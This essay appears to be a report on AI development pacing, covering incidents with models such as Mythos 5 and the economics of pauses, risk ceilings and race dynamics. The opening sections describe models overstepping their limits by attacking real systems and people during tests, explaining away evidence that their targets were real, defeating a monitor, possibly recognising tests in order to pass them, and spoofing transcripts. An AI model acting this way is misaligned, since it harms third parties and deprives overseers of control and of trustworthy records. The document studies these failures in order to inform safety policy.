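Failures may also become harder to notice. In a September assessment, Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. One error had defeated two layers of protection, as critics of layered safeguards fear. Records can also be misleading. METR, an independent organisation that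 evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

People acted once they knew about the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused cybersecurity testing, and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic added monitors that can stop a test while it is running, and asked outside testers to follow stricter rules on isolation and supervision. It also signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its transcripts and staff. Other organisations ran checks too. METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations and reported no evidence so far of AI agents hacking outsiders.

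But the first lesson Anthropic drew was partly wrong. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what people want. This was close to the "technical glitch" that Sterri and Skjelbred predict, and fixing the configuration would have seemed to solve most of the problem. By September, after closer study, Anthropic had concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed. The correction was quick, taking about six weeks, but it depended on the company's willingness to reconsider its own explanation.

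Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both behaviours in its models. While training Mythos 5, it nevertheless left out some exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits, partly because staff found the version without them much more usable. Its tests showed slightly worse behaviour, which it judged to be within normal variation. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. Only break-ins at real companies prompted a thorough response, which supports the holists' suspicion that people learn less from small failures than from serious ones.

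It is also unclear how much the models themselves have improved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, but in only 31% with Claude Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 may have been an unusually bad model rather than the start of a trend that the incidents reversed. Anthropic cautions against using this test to rank the models precisely. The incidents also cannot explain all of the progress, because the models' tendency to explain away evidence had been falling before Anthropic began to track it closely.

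The British government's AI Security Institute investigated an incident in one of its own tests, in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions against real people and systems. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The improvement may come from better training, or from the newer models' ability to recognise a test. If they are recognising tests, the models have partly learned from the warning how to pass them.

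Outside scrutiny is growing, but unevenly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

The incidents also changed how companies test models far more than how fast they build them. Most of the paused training had resumed by the end of August, although Anthropic has since backed coordinated limits on the speed of development. If companies usually respond to a small failure by improving their tests and continuing development, the calculation that counts only the first failure is misleading, and preventing failures is worth more than having them happen earlier.

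The incidents happened during tests, on models running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for the public, so they don't show that warnings require faster deployment. Anthropic found that its safeguards against hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A company can therefore look for early failures in well-contained tests before releasing anything. Rapid deployment might even make failures less instructive. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that dangerous industries stay safe by keeping up the means to report, challenge and recover from mistakes, and that heavy reliance on AI can erode those means. A hospital that had lost the staff able to question an AI system's advice might learn nothing from an early failure.

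## How much safety does a delay buy?

If people can prevent a failure, that is better than having it early. Premise 1 of the argument for speed is that they can't, at least in the time a delay would provide, while the case for measured steps is that they can. The disagreement is about safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety work lowers the hazard rate. If each month of work removes a tenth of the remaining danger from every later system, a year removes 72% of it, but if each month removes only a thousandth, a year removes about 1%. Nobody has measured safety productivity in these terms, so the most careful work on the question is about how high it would have to be to justify a delay.

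Most of that work is about slower development, not slower deployment, and some of the proposals would actually expand deployment.

### What a month buys

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (not the Gans who modelled learning), describes an imaginary AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and doing safety research. At full speed, the company uses 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

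Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

The catastrophe in Gan's scenario is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate rises so steeply with capability that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A month of safety research at the usual 5% share adds 0.086, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3%.

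A short pause in development lowers the total risk if

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > hazard per month while waiting

At the start, the remaining hazard totals 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The left side is about 0.119 and the right side about 0.002, so a month's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. If the company also moved its capability research computers to safety research for that month, the chance would fall to about 68%. By month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and less future hazard remains for the research to reduce.

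These results assume that, after the delay, the company follows the same path it would have followed without it. Even so, three percentage points is a very large gain from a one-month delay. In the inequality for waiting, a Δp of that size would justify giving up almost any benefit a month could bring.

### Two promises that may not fit together

A regulator who slows AI development usually wants to promise that the danger will stay below some limit and that the delay will not let a rival overtake. Gan's scenario caps the combined hazard rate of three leading companies at about 5% a month, and the delay to each new level of capability at 12 months.

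We can calculate whether the regulator can keep both promises. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that hazard about 5.84 times to bring it down to the ceiling, since 2^5.84 is about 57.

The fastest way to learn is to put all computing power into safety research. That is 20 times the usual share, but under the model's assumption of diminishing returns, knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.94 months, so 5.84 halvings take 17.2 months. This fits within the company's 30 months, which are the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

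However, the work fits within the 30 months only if safety research is at least 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as the scenario supposes. At half the supposed productivity, the work would take 34 months. A regulator who can't rule out productivity below the 0.57 limit can't guarantee both promises, however well the rules are designed. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the work wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes the fastest possible learning for all 30 months.

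The ceiling also allows more risk than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at 5% a month for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. A monthly ceiling protects people well only if the actual hazard is far below it most of the time.

### Learn, then replay

The calculation so far leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore sets out a plan, called "learn-then-replay", that includes both safety research and building the model. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and builds no stronger models. It then develops its models exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

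The second stage slows progress little because computing power keeps growing. The pool of computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it is four times as large. Research that would have taken half of the original pool now takes an eighth of the larger one. The company can keep to its old pace and still put the other seven eighths into safety research.

Learn-then-replay keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the supposed value. This threshold is higher than the 0.57 from the simpler calculation, mainly because that calculation left out the step hazard of training each stronger model. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other plan would work. At 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. At the full supposed value, the chance falls to 2%.

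Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The loss is very uneven, because they get nothing for the first 30 months. A regulator who is confident of the full assumed productivity can choose a version in which the company learns for only 7.5 months and serves customers while it catches up. Customers then lose 4.1% of five-year services, though still about half of the services in the first two years, and an 8% risk remains.

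The model assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. But a real company following this plan would have no customers for 30 months and would struggle to pay for computing power that quadruples every year. Without that growth, catching up would take a much larger share of its computers. Governments or patient investors might cover the cost, but the 13% figure doesn't include it.

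The plan also depends on early safety knowledge working on later models, but what researchers learn from studying a weak model for a year may apply only to weak models. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of development, learn-then-replay would require safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

### If safety research barely works

As safety productivity falls towards zero, the time needed to get under the ceiling grows without limit. At a quarter of the assumed value, getting there takes at least 69 months of full-time safety research, and at a tenth it takes more than 14 years. At zero, no amount of time is enough, and the company is in the valley.

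In these conditions, a risk ceiling limits the danger but lets the delay grow. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling delays development by 25 months at half the supposed productivity and by 52 months at a quarter. Under a rule that fixes how the company divides its computing power, the dates stay the same and the danger grows. At zero productivity, one such rule, which limits the company to older models for its research, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. This is because it slows progress most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

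Low productivity in safety research doesn't always make a pause harmful, though. The table shows how productive it has to be for a short pause to lower total risk. These thresholds follow from the scenario's formulas, with the full-speed risk held at 75%, the usual share of safety research during the pause, and the same path afterwards.

| When the pause begins | Least productivity at which it helps, as a share of the supposed value |
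|---|---|
| Start | 2% |
| Month 6 | 4% |
| Month 12 | 17% |
| Month 15 | 57% |
| Month 17 | 322% |

At the start, a pause helps even if safety research is almost 50 times less productive than assumed, because waiting then carries almost no risk. One month before the end, a pause helps only if the research is more than three times as productive as assumed. People who say that delay does not improve safety may therefore be right about a company that already has a very dangerous model in use but wrong about the same company a year earlier. They need to show both that safety work achieves very little and that waiting is dangerous, or at least harmful in some other way.

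### How much of this is guesswork

The scenario's inputs are forecasters' judgements. Its most important number, the productivity of safety research, is derived from two of them and not from any experiment on a safety method. The AI Futures Project guessed that a full-speed transition would carry a 75% risk, and that a good system of risk limits would cut this to about 40%. Gan treated the second guess as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, then calculated how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect, which came to 8.3% a month.

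A small change in the forecasters' guess makes a large difference. If they had said 60% instead of 40%, the same method would have put productivity at about 43% of the scenario's value, and no rule could have guaranteed both promises. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers its figures only as an example and says its authors are highly uncertain about how hard the safety problem is.

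Other forecasters think the starting risk is much lower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk makes a fixed ceiling easier to meet, but the productivity needed doesn't change if the ceiling is lowered in proportion.

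The model is most useful for showing which facts would settle the argument. A regulator needs to know only that the productivity of safety research is above some minimum, not its exact value. Good evidence that it exceeds 0.69 times the assumed value would be enough for the regulator to make both promises, and stronger evidence would make them easier to keep.

### Safety research without delay

A company can also increase safety without slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, they receive less service, but every new capability still arrives on schedule.

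In the main example, customers give up about two months' worth of average service over the 18-month period, and the company spends the freed computing power on safety research, much of it early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. For the same loss of service, the best rule tested that also slows capability research reduces the chance by less than one additional percentage point. At this level of lost service, nearly all of the gain therefore comes from the extra safety research rather than the delay.

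Delay matters more when society is willing to give up more. Learn-then-replay reaches 2% at the same productivity, but customers lose far more. Slowing capability research also becomes the better option if customers would gain little from having the final AI model sooner, which could happen if the training computers were poorly suited to serving the public. Gan cites one leading company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a split like that, taking the computing power from capability research is the better choice in the model.

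Jones's models of growth and extinction are about how much risk to accept. In 2025, Jones turned to how much to spend on reducing it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million that Americans implicitly pay to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that amount is 5% to 6% of national income a year.

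Those sums are right only if the money removes the whole risk. Each person should pay at most $10,000 if it removed a tenth of the risk, and nothing if it removed none. Jones's fuller model allows for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about how well the spending works. It still supports spending at least 1% of national income a year, even for people who give no weight to future generations. The case for spending therefore holds even when its effectiveness is quite uncertain, but not when a harm can't be mitigated at all. Gan notes that Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

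### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project published its proposals in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. The project's four options would slow development in different ways, and most would leave deployment alone or expand it.

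| Option | Effect on development | Effect on deployment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause, with all computing power serving customers | Stops nearly all of it | Expands use of existing models | Companies can store up training data and find ways to run models more efficiently |
| Minimum shares, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Slows it sharply | Expands use of existing models | Companies may keep their best code out of research they have to publish |
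| AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Slows it most when progress is fastest | No direct limit | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on the risk each company creates, such as 1% a month | Slows it when assessors find it too dangerous | May force a company to withdraw a model | Assessors can be wrong, biased or under pressure |

The group suggests starting with the pause, since it takes the least preparation, and moving to harder rules later. The requirement to publish safety research is meant to solve an enforcement problem. Outsiders can't easily tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. If a company has to publish everything it does with a quarter of its computers, it gains little by using that quarter for capability research, because its competitors get the results too.

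The group prefers the risk cap, provided that assessors can apply it well. If a company caught one of its models trying to make the next model loyal to itself, slowing down would help somewhat, but withdrawing the model would help more. Only the risk cap rewards a company for withdrawing it. The group admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

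It also objects that fixed shares of computing power add most of their extra time early in the transition. It argues that the time is more useful late, when hurrying is more dangerous and more capable AI systems can help with the safety work. Bostrom's advice to pause once the finished system exists rests on a similar hope. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, however, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later pause of the same length lowers it further.

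If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn early stops being useful, the best time to start a pause moves to the tenth month. A pause then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The gain from waiting is small even under these favourable assumptions, and a company that plans to pause late may pause too late.

The group's members disagree about whether to begin aggressive slowing now. They agree that milder trial runs should begin immediately and that aggressive slowing should start by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

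### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had long thought that a pause would achieve little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he changed his mind because safety researchers can now learn more from AI models. When people called for a pause in 2023, he argues, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei now believes that an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the chance of disaster.

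Two events prompted the September essay. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents could seize control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that AI companies need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too.

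The claim about bacteria is plausible, and it fits the idea that mitigation may be impossible now but possible later. However, if safety research was nearly useless on weak models, some of today's research may also prove nearly useless on much stronger ones. Amodei gives reasons to expect progress but does not estimate how much danger a year of work would remove.

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks of AI very small, and he rejected the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This comes close to directly denying premise 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic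 and social ones, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

The second essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. They would also stop AI from improving itself without human involvement and control the overall pace of development. One measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new laws, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees.

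Anthropic adopted a voluntary waiting period of only 14 days, which limits how it uses a new model in its own research. This slows development but doesn't by itself delay public release. Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the purpose was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delays deployment.

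Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. If six more generations of models remain before nobody can stop AI, waiting 14 days after each adds only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop without waiting for its competitors to agree. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

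The 84 days are a fair measure of how little time the rule adds, but how much safety that time provides depends on how productive safety research is. 84 days could matter a good deal if the research were very productive. If it achieved nothing, neither the 84 days nor the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to impose would help much. Häggström's calculation is a stronger objection to the commitment than to waiting periods in general.

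Other critics look at who would benefit from a delay. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that slower progress would also solve business problems for the leading companies, whose models are improving faster than the market can adjust. Thompson also doubts that people can foresee the dangers well enough to plan for them, and would rather trust humanity to work things out along the way. This kind of learning by doing works only for harms that people can survive and correct.

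Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic would be helping to write its own rules. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because governments force them to. Evaluators who earn far less than the staff beside them may also apply for jobs at the company they are judging. This is a serious problem for the risk cap in particular, because the cap works only if somebody measures the danger honestly. An assessor under the company's influence could report a low risk regardless of what the safety work had achieved.

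### What is known about the pace of safety work

Anthropic's six-week delay is one of the few cases in which a company has reported how it used the extra time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is evidence that the delay was useful, but it is hard to estimate how much it reduced risk without knowing how serious the issues were, how many remain, and how many the staff would have fixed without the delay.

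Repeated tests of the same behaviour come closer to measuring safety productivity. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, severely harmful actions fell by about 1.3 halvings from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, while Gan's scenario requires 5.84. But the test covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and older models had already done better than both, so the drop may only have undone an earlier mistake.

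The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. No comparable figure exists for safety methods. If AI speeds up safety research just as much, a month of delay may provide more protection than it used to. If it mostly speeds up capability research, safety researchers will have less time to protect each new model unless somebody slows development.

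## Does delay still help if others go ahead?

Most of the calculations so far involve a single developer, whose decision to wait delays the danger for everyone. If rivals are close behind, waiting may change only whose system arrives first. This is the worry behind premise 2 of the argument for speed. Karnofsky compares the dilemma to a race through a minefield, where every runner wants to be in front but a mine that any of them steps on can kill them all.

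Developers can therefore mitigate some harms together that none of them could mitigate alone. Suppose five companies offer models that could help a terrorist, who needs only one. If one company adds a working safeguard, the danger hardly changes because the terrorist can use another company's model, but the danger falls if all five add it.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose companies A and B have each finished a powerful system. Each can launch now, at a 20% risk of catastrophe, or spend a year on safety work and launch at a 5% risk. Whether a catastrophe happens depends only on the first system launched. If there is no catastrophe, the company that launched first gets a payoff of 100 and the other gets 20, or each gets 60 if they launch together. If there is one, both get nothing. The table shows each company's expected payoff.

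| | B launches now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A launches now | A 48, B 48 | A 80, B 16 |
| A waits | A 16, B 80 | A 57, B 57 |

A does better by launching now whatever B does, getting 80 instead of 57 if B waits and 48 instead of 16 if B launches. The same is true for B, so both launch and end up with 48 each and a 20% risk. If both had waited, they would have had 57 each and a 5% risk. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

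If the risk of launching now rises above 43%, launching is worth less than the 57 each company gets when both wait, even if the rival holds back. Neither company then wants to launch first. But if B launches anyway, A should still launch too, because A faces the risk from B's system either way. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts.

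If the second launch added a separate risk, a company facing a risk above 68% would do better to wait even if its rival launched. Much of the disagreement between the published models comes from their different assumptions about whether a second system adds danger or arrives too late to matter.

### Using a lead

Now suppose A is ahead. It could launch today at a 20% risk, and B will launch the same capability some months later. A can spend its lead on safety work and launch just before B does. The table shows the remaining risk, again assuming that the first launch determines whether the harm occurs.

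| Monthly fall in A's risk from safety work | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2% | 18.8% | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 1.4% |

If A's work can reduce the danger, each month of its lead is worth using for that work, and the existence of a rival is not a reason to launch today. If the work can't reduce the danger, the length of the lead makes no difference.

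Waiting too long can backfire if B is careless. Suppose B would launch at a 40% risk. A could launch now at a 20% risk, but plans to wait six months and cut that risk by a tenth each month. If B launches before A does, the risk is 40% instead of 20%. A's plan still lowers the average risk as long as the chance of B launching first is below 32%. If B were more careful than A, with a risk of 10%, for example, A could make everyone safer by letting B go first.

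For some harms, A's restraint helps no matter how close B is. If each model in use can cause its own accidents, and each company's launch carries an independent 20% risk of one, the chance of at least one accident is 36% when both launch and 20% when only B does. For crimes that need just one capable model, A's restraint postpones the harm until B launches. That helps only if people use the delay, for example to patch their software.

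### How far behind are the rivals?

Amodei puts the gap between the leading American companies at a few months or less in most cases. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months for the gap between a leading country and its rival. If safety work cuts A's risk by 10% a month, a four-month lead would reduce it from 20% to 13%, and an eight-month lead would reduce it to 9%.

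Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. In Gan's model, a lead of this kind gives the leader more time, because a follower with fewer chips does less research of its own.

If the leader stopped, a rival six months behind could take longer than six months to catch up, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader and it would have less and less left to copy. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind and initially owes 81% of its progress to the leader's discoveries needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need six months. Gan derived the 81% from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lag and the catch-up time, not from measurements.

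In this model, a leader that pauses alone can, for a while, lower the risk of catastrophe nearly as much as if its rival paused too. If two countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both lowers it to 27%. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country reaches AI that outperforms top experts at everything. If each country's systems instead stay dangerous until that country reaches such AI itself, the leader's lone pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

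The timing of the restraint matters too. A monthly risk ceiling on the leader's companies cuts the danger from their own systems but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because the ceiling slows them most near the end, when the follower can catch up to systems that are already very dangerous.

### Why companies don't slow down together

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows, and catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

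More competitors make this race more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both speed and safety, but raises the risk when there are many. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The three economists also find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down as well.

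*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much competing companies would slow down. Three companies race through the same 18-month transition as in Gan's earlier scenario, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If just one company slowed that much, the other two would reduce the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%.

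One company's restraint thus achieves only 27% of what the common rule achieves, but it still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. Rivals don't always respond this way, though. When the prize for winning is small compared with what every company keeps regardless of who wins, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

Gan's formula shows what holds the companies back. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

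Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%. Under a common rule nobody gains a head start, and everybody's danger counts in full, so a month is worth waiting if it lowers the hazard by only 0.25%.

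Gan chose κ to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the large second term is weak evidence that the fear of losing the prize drives the race. The 7.5% is the value needed to explain such a race, and nobody has observed it. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains, on average, less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule.

In Gan's model, acting together also doesn't make delay worthwhile when nobody can mitigate the harm. If safety research taught the companies nothing, they wouldn't slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule, because a slower transition would only mean more time in danger.

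In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan expects faster racing to offset part of the benefit of such agreements. If the three companies Gan considers all raised their safety share of computing power from 5% to 25%, they would also move more into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would fall to 4%. Companies could also remove the incentive to race by all publishing their capability findings immediately, so that none could get ahead. In practice, they publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

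### "Others will do it anyway"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, states this claim most starkly. In ordinary investment theory, a firm facing a costly and uncertain decision benefits from waiting because it avoids making a mistake. In Tan's model, waiting loses that value because a rival's mistake would ruin the firm even if it waited.

Some invented numbers show how. Launching costs 10 and has an 80% chance of going safely, in which case whoever launched first wins a prize worth 25. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both players 100. Launching first is worth

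0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10

and letting the rival launch is worth −0.2 × 100, or −20. A player launches to lose 10 instead of 20. If the catastrophe cost 1,000, the choice would be between −190 and −200, and launching would still be better by 10. The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. With a cost of 100, players launch at an expected loss whenever the prize is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, a range that Tan calls the suicide region. It grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

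The algebra is right, but it compares launching with only one alternative, in which the rival launches immediately and just as dangerously. If neither launched, both would get 0, which is better than −10. Tan leaves this option out, arguing that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. Anyone who doubts that others will launch anyway can therefore accept the algebra and still reject the model's conclusion.

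The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the option back. Let W be the value of winning, D the loss from catastrophe, and p the chance that a system causes one. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD, so a player prefers to pause as well when

p > W / (W + D)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk of catastrophe above 10% makes the race a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. A treaty then needs to reassure each side that the other is holding back more than it needs to punish violations. One commenter replies that W, the value of winning, may be enormous for a leader who hopes superintelligence will abolish ageing. That would raise the risk threshold, as it did in Bostrom's calculations.

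In a stag hunt, the claim that others will go ahead can become true because companies believe it. In the first example, with a 50% risk, each company gets 57 if both wait and 30 if both launch. A company should launch if it thinks the other is more than 26% likely to launch, so moderate suspicion on each side is enough to start a race that neither wants.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same thing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a richer model in which two firms can change speed at any time while safety advances at a steady rate. At low risk the firms race, and at high risk racing can't last. In between, either racing or restraint can last, and strictly inside that range, two firms that start level with safety would both prefer restraint. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, so the harder a harm is to mitigate, the harder it will be to hold rivals back.

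*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar evidence from a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development. Telling developers that they are losing may therefore be dangerous, whether or not it is true.

The claim is also convenient for companies, because it lets them present a profitable decision as a regrettable necessity. It combines easily with a company's belief that it is the safest, which gives it an extra incentive to launch first that Tan calls the saviour premium. In the numerical example, suppose a player thinks its own launch would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%. Its premium for going first is 0.1 × 100, or 10, which covers the whole cost of launching, so it will launch for any prize.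 Fearing catastrophe more makes it more eager to launch. Two rivals can easily each believe that the other is less safe, and Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and Altman as making arguments of this kind.

Some people drew a similar conclusion about the industry's open letter on pacing, whose signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). According to The AI Daily Brief, critics complained that companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The complaint is partly fair, because a company that wants a common rule may still be making too little use of the lead it has. But Bueno de Mesquita observes that firms may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, since such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

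### Agreements that get harder to keep

Rivals who would rather wait together need a way to check on each other. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how an international limit on AI development would work. States would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, but people could keep using existing models. To enforce the ban, states would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track chip production so that new chips went only there. They would also restrict research into ways around the threshold, such as training a powerful model with less computing power or across scattered sites.

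Nearly all of this concerns development. A public release is easy to see, but a company or government can use a model privately for months before anyone outside knows. Fudenberg and Koh show that when risk is moderate, such a lag can make restraint impossible to sustain, because a developer that cheats builds a longer lead before its rival can respond. This complicates Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and deploy slowly. To outsiders, a laboratory that holds back a finished system for a year looks much like one that is secretly racing, unless it lets others see what the system can do.

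Even a well-monitored pause becomes harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes two countries that stop capability research but keep accumulating chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but the later the follower cheated, the more chips it would have and the faster it would catch up. It would need 12 months to match the leader's frozen model if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years in.

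Gan then asks whether monitoring can deter cheating without imposing a burden that either side would reject. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the race and gets 1.0. At the start, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to detect cheating faster to keep the same chance.

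| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, to each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

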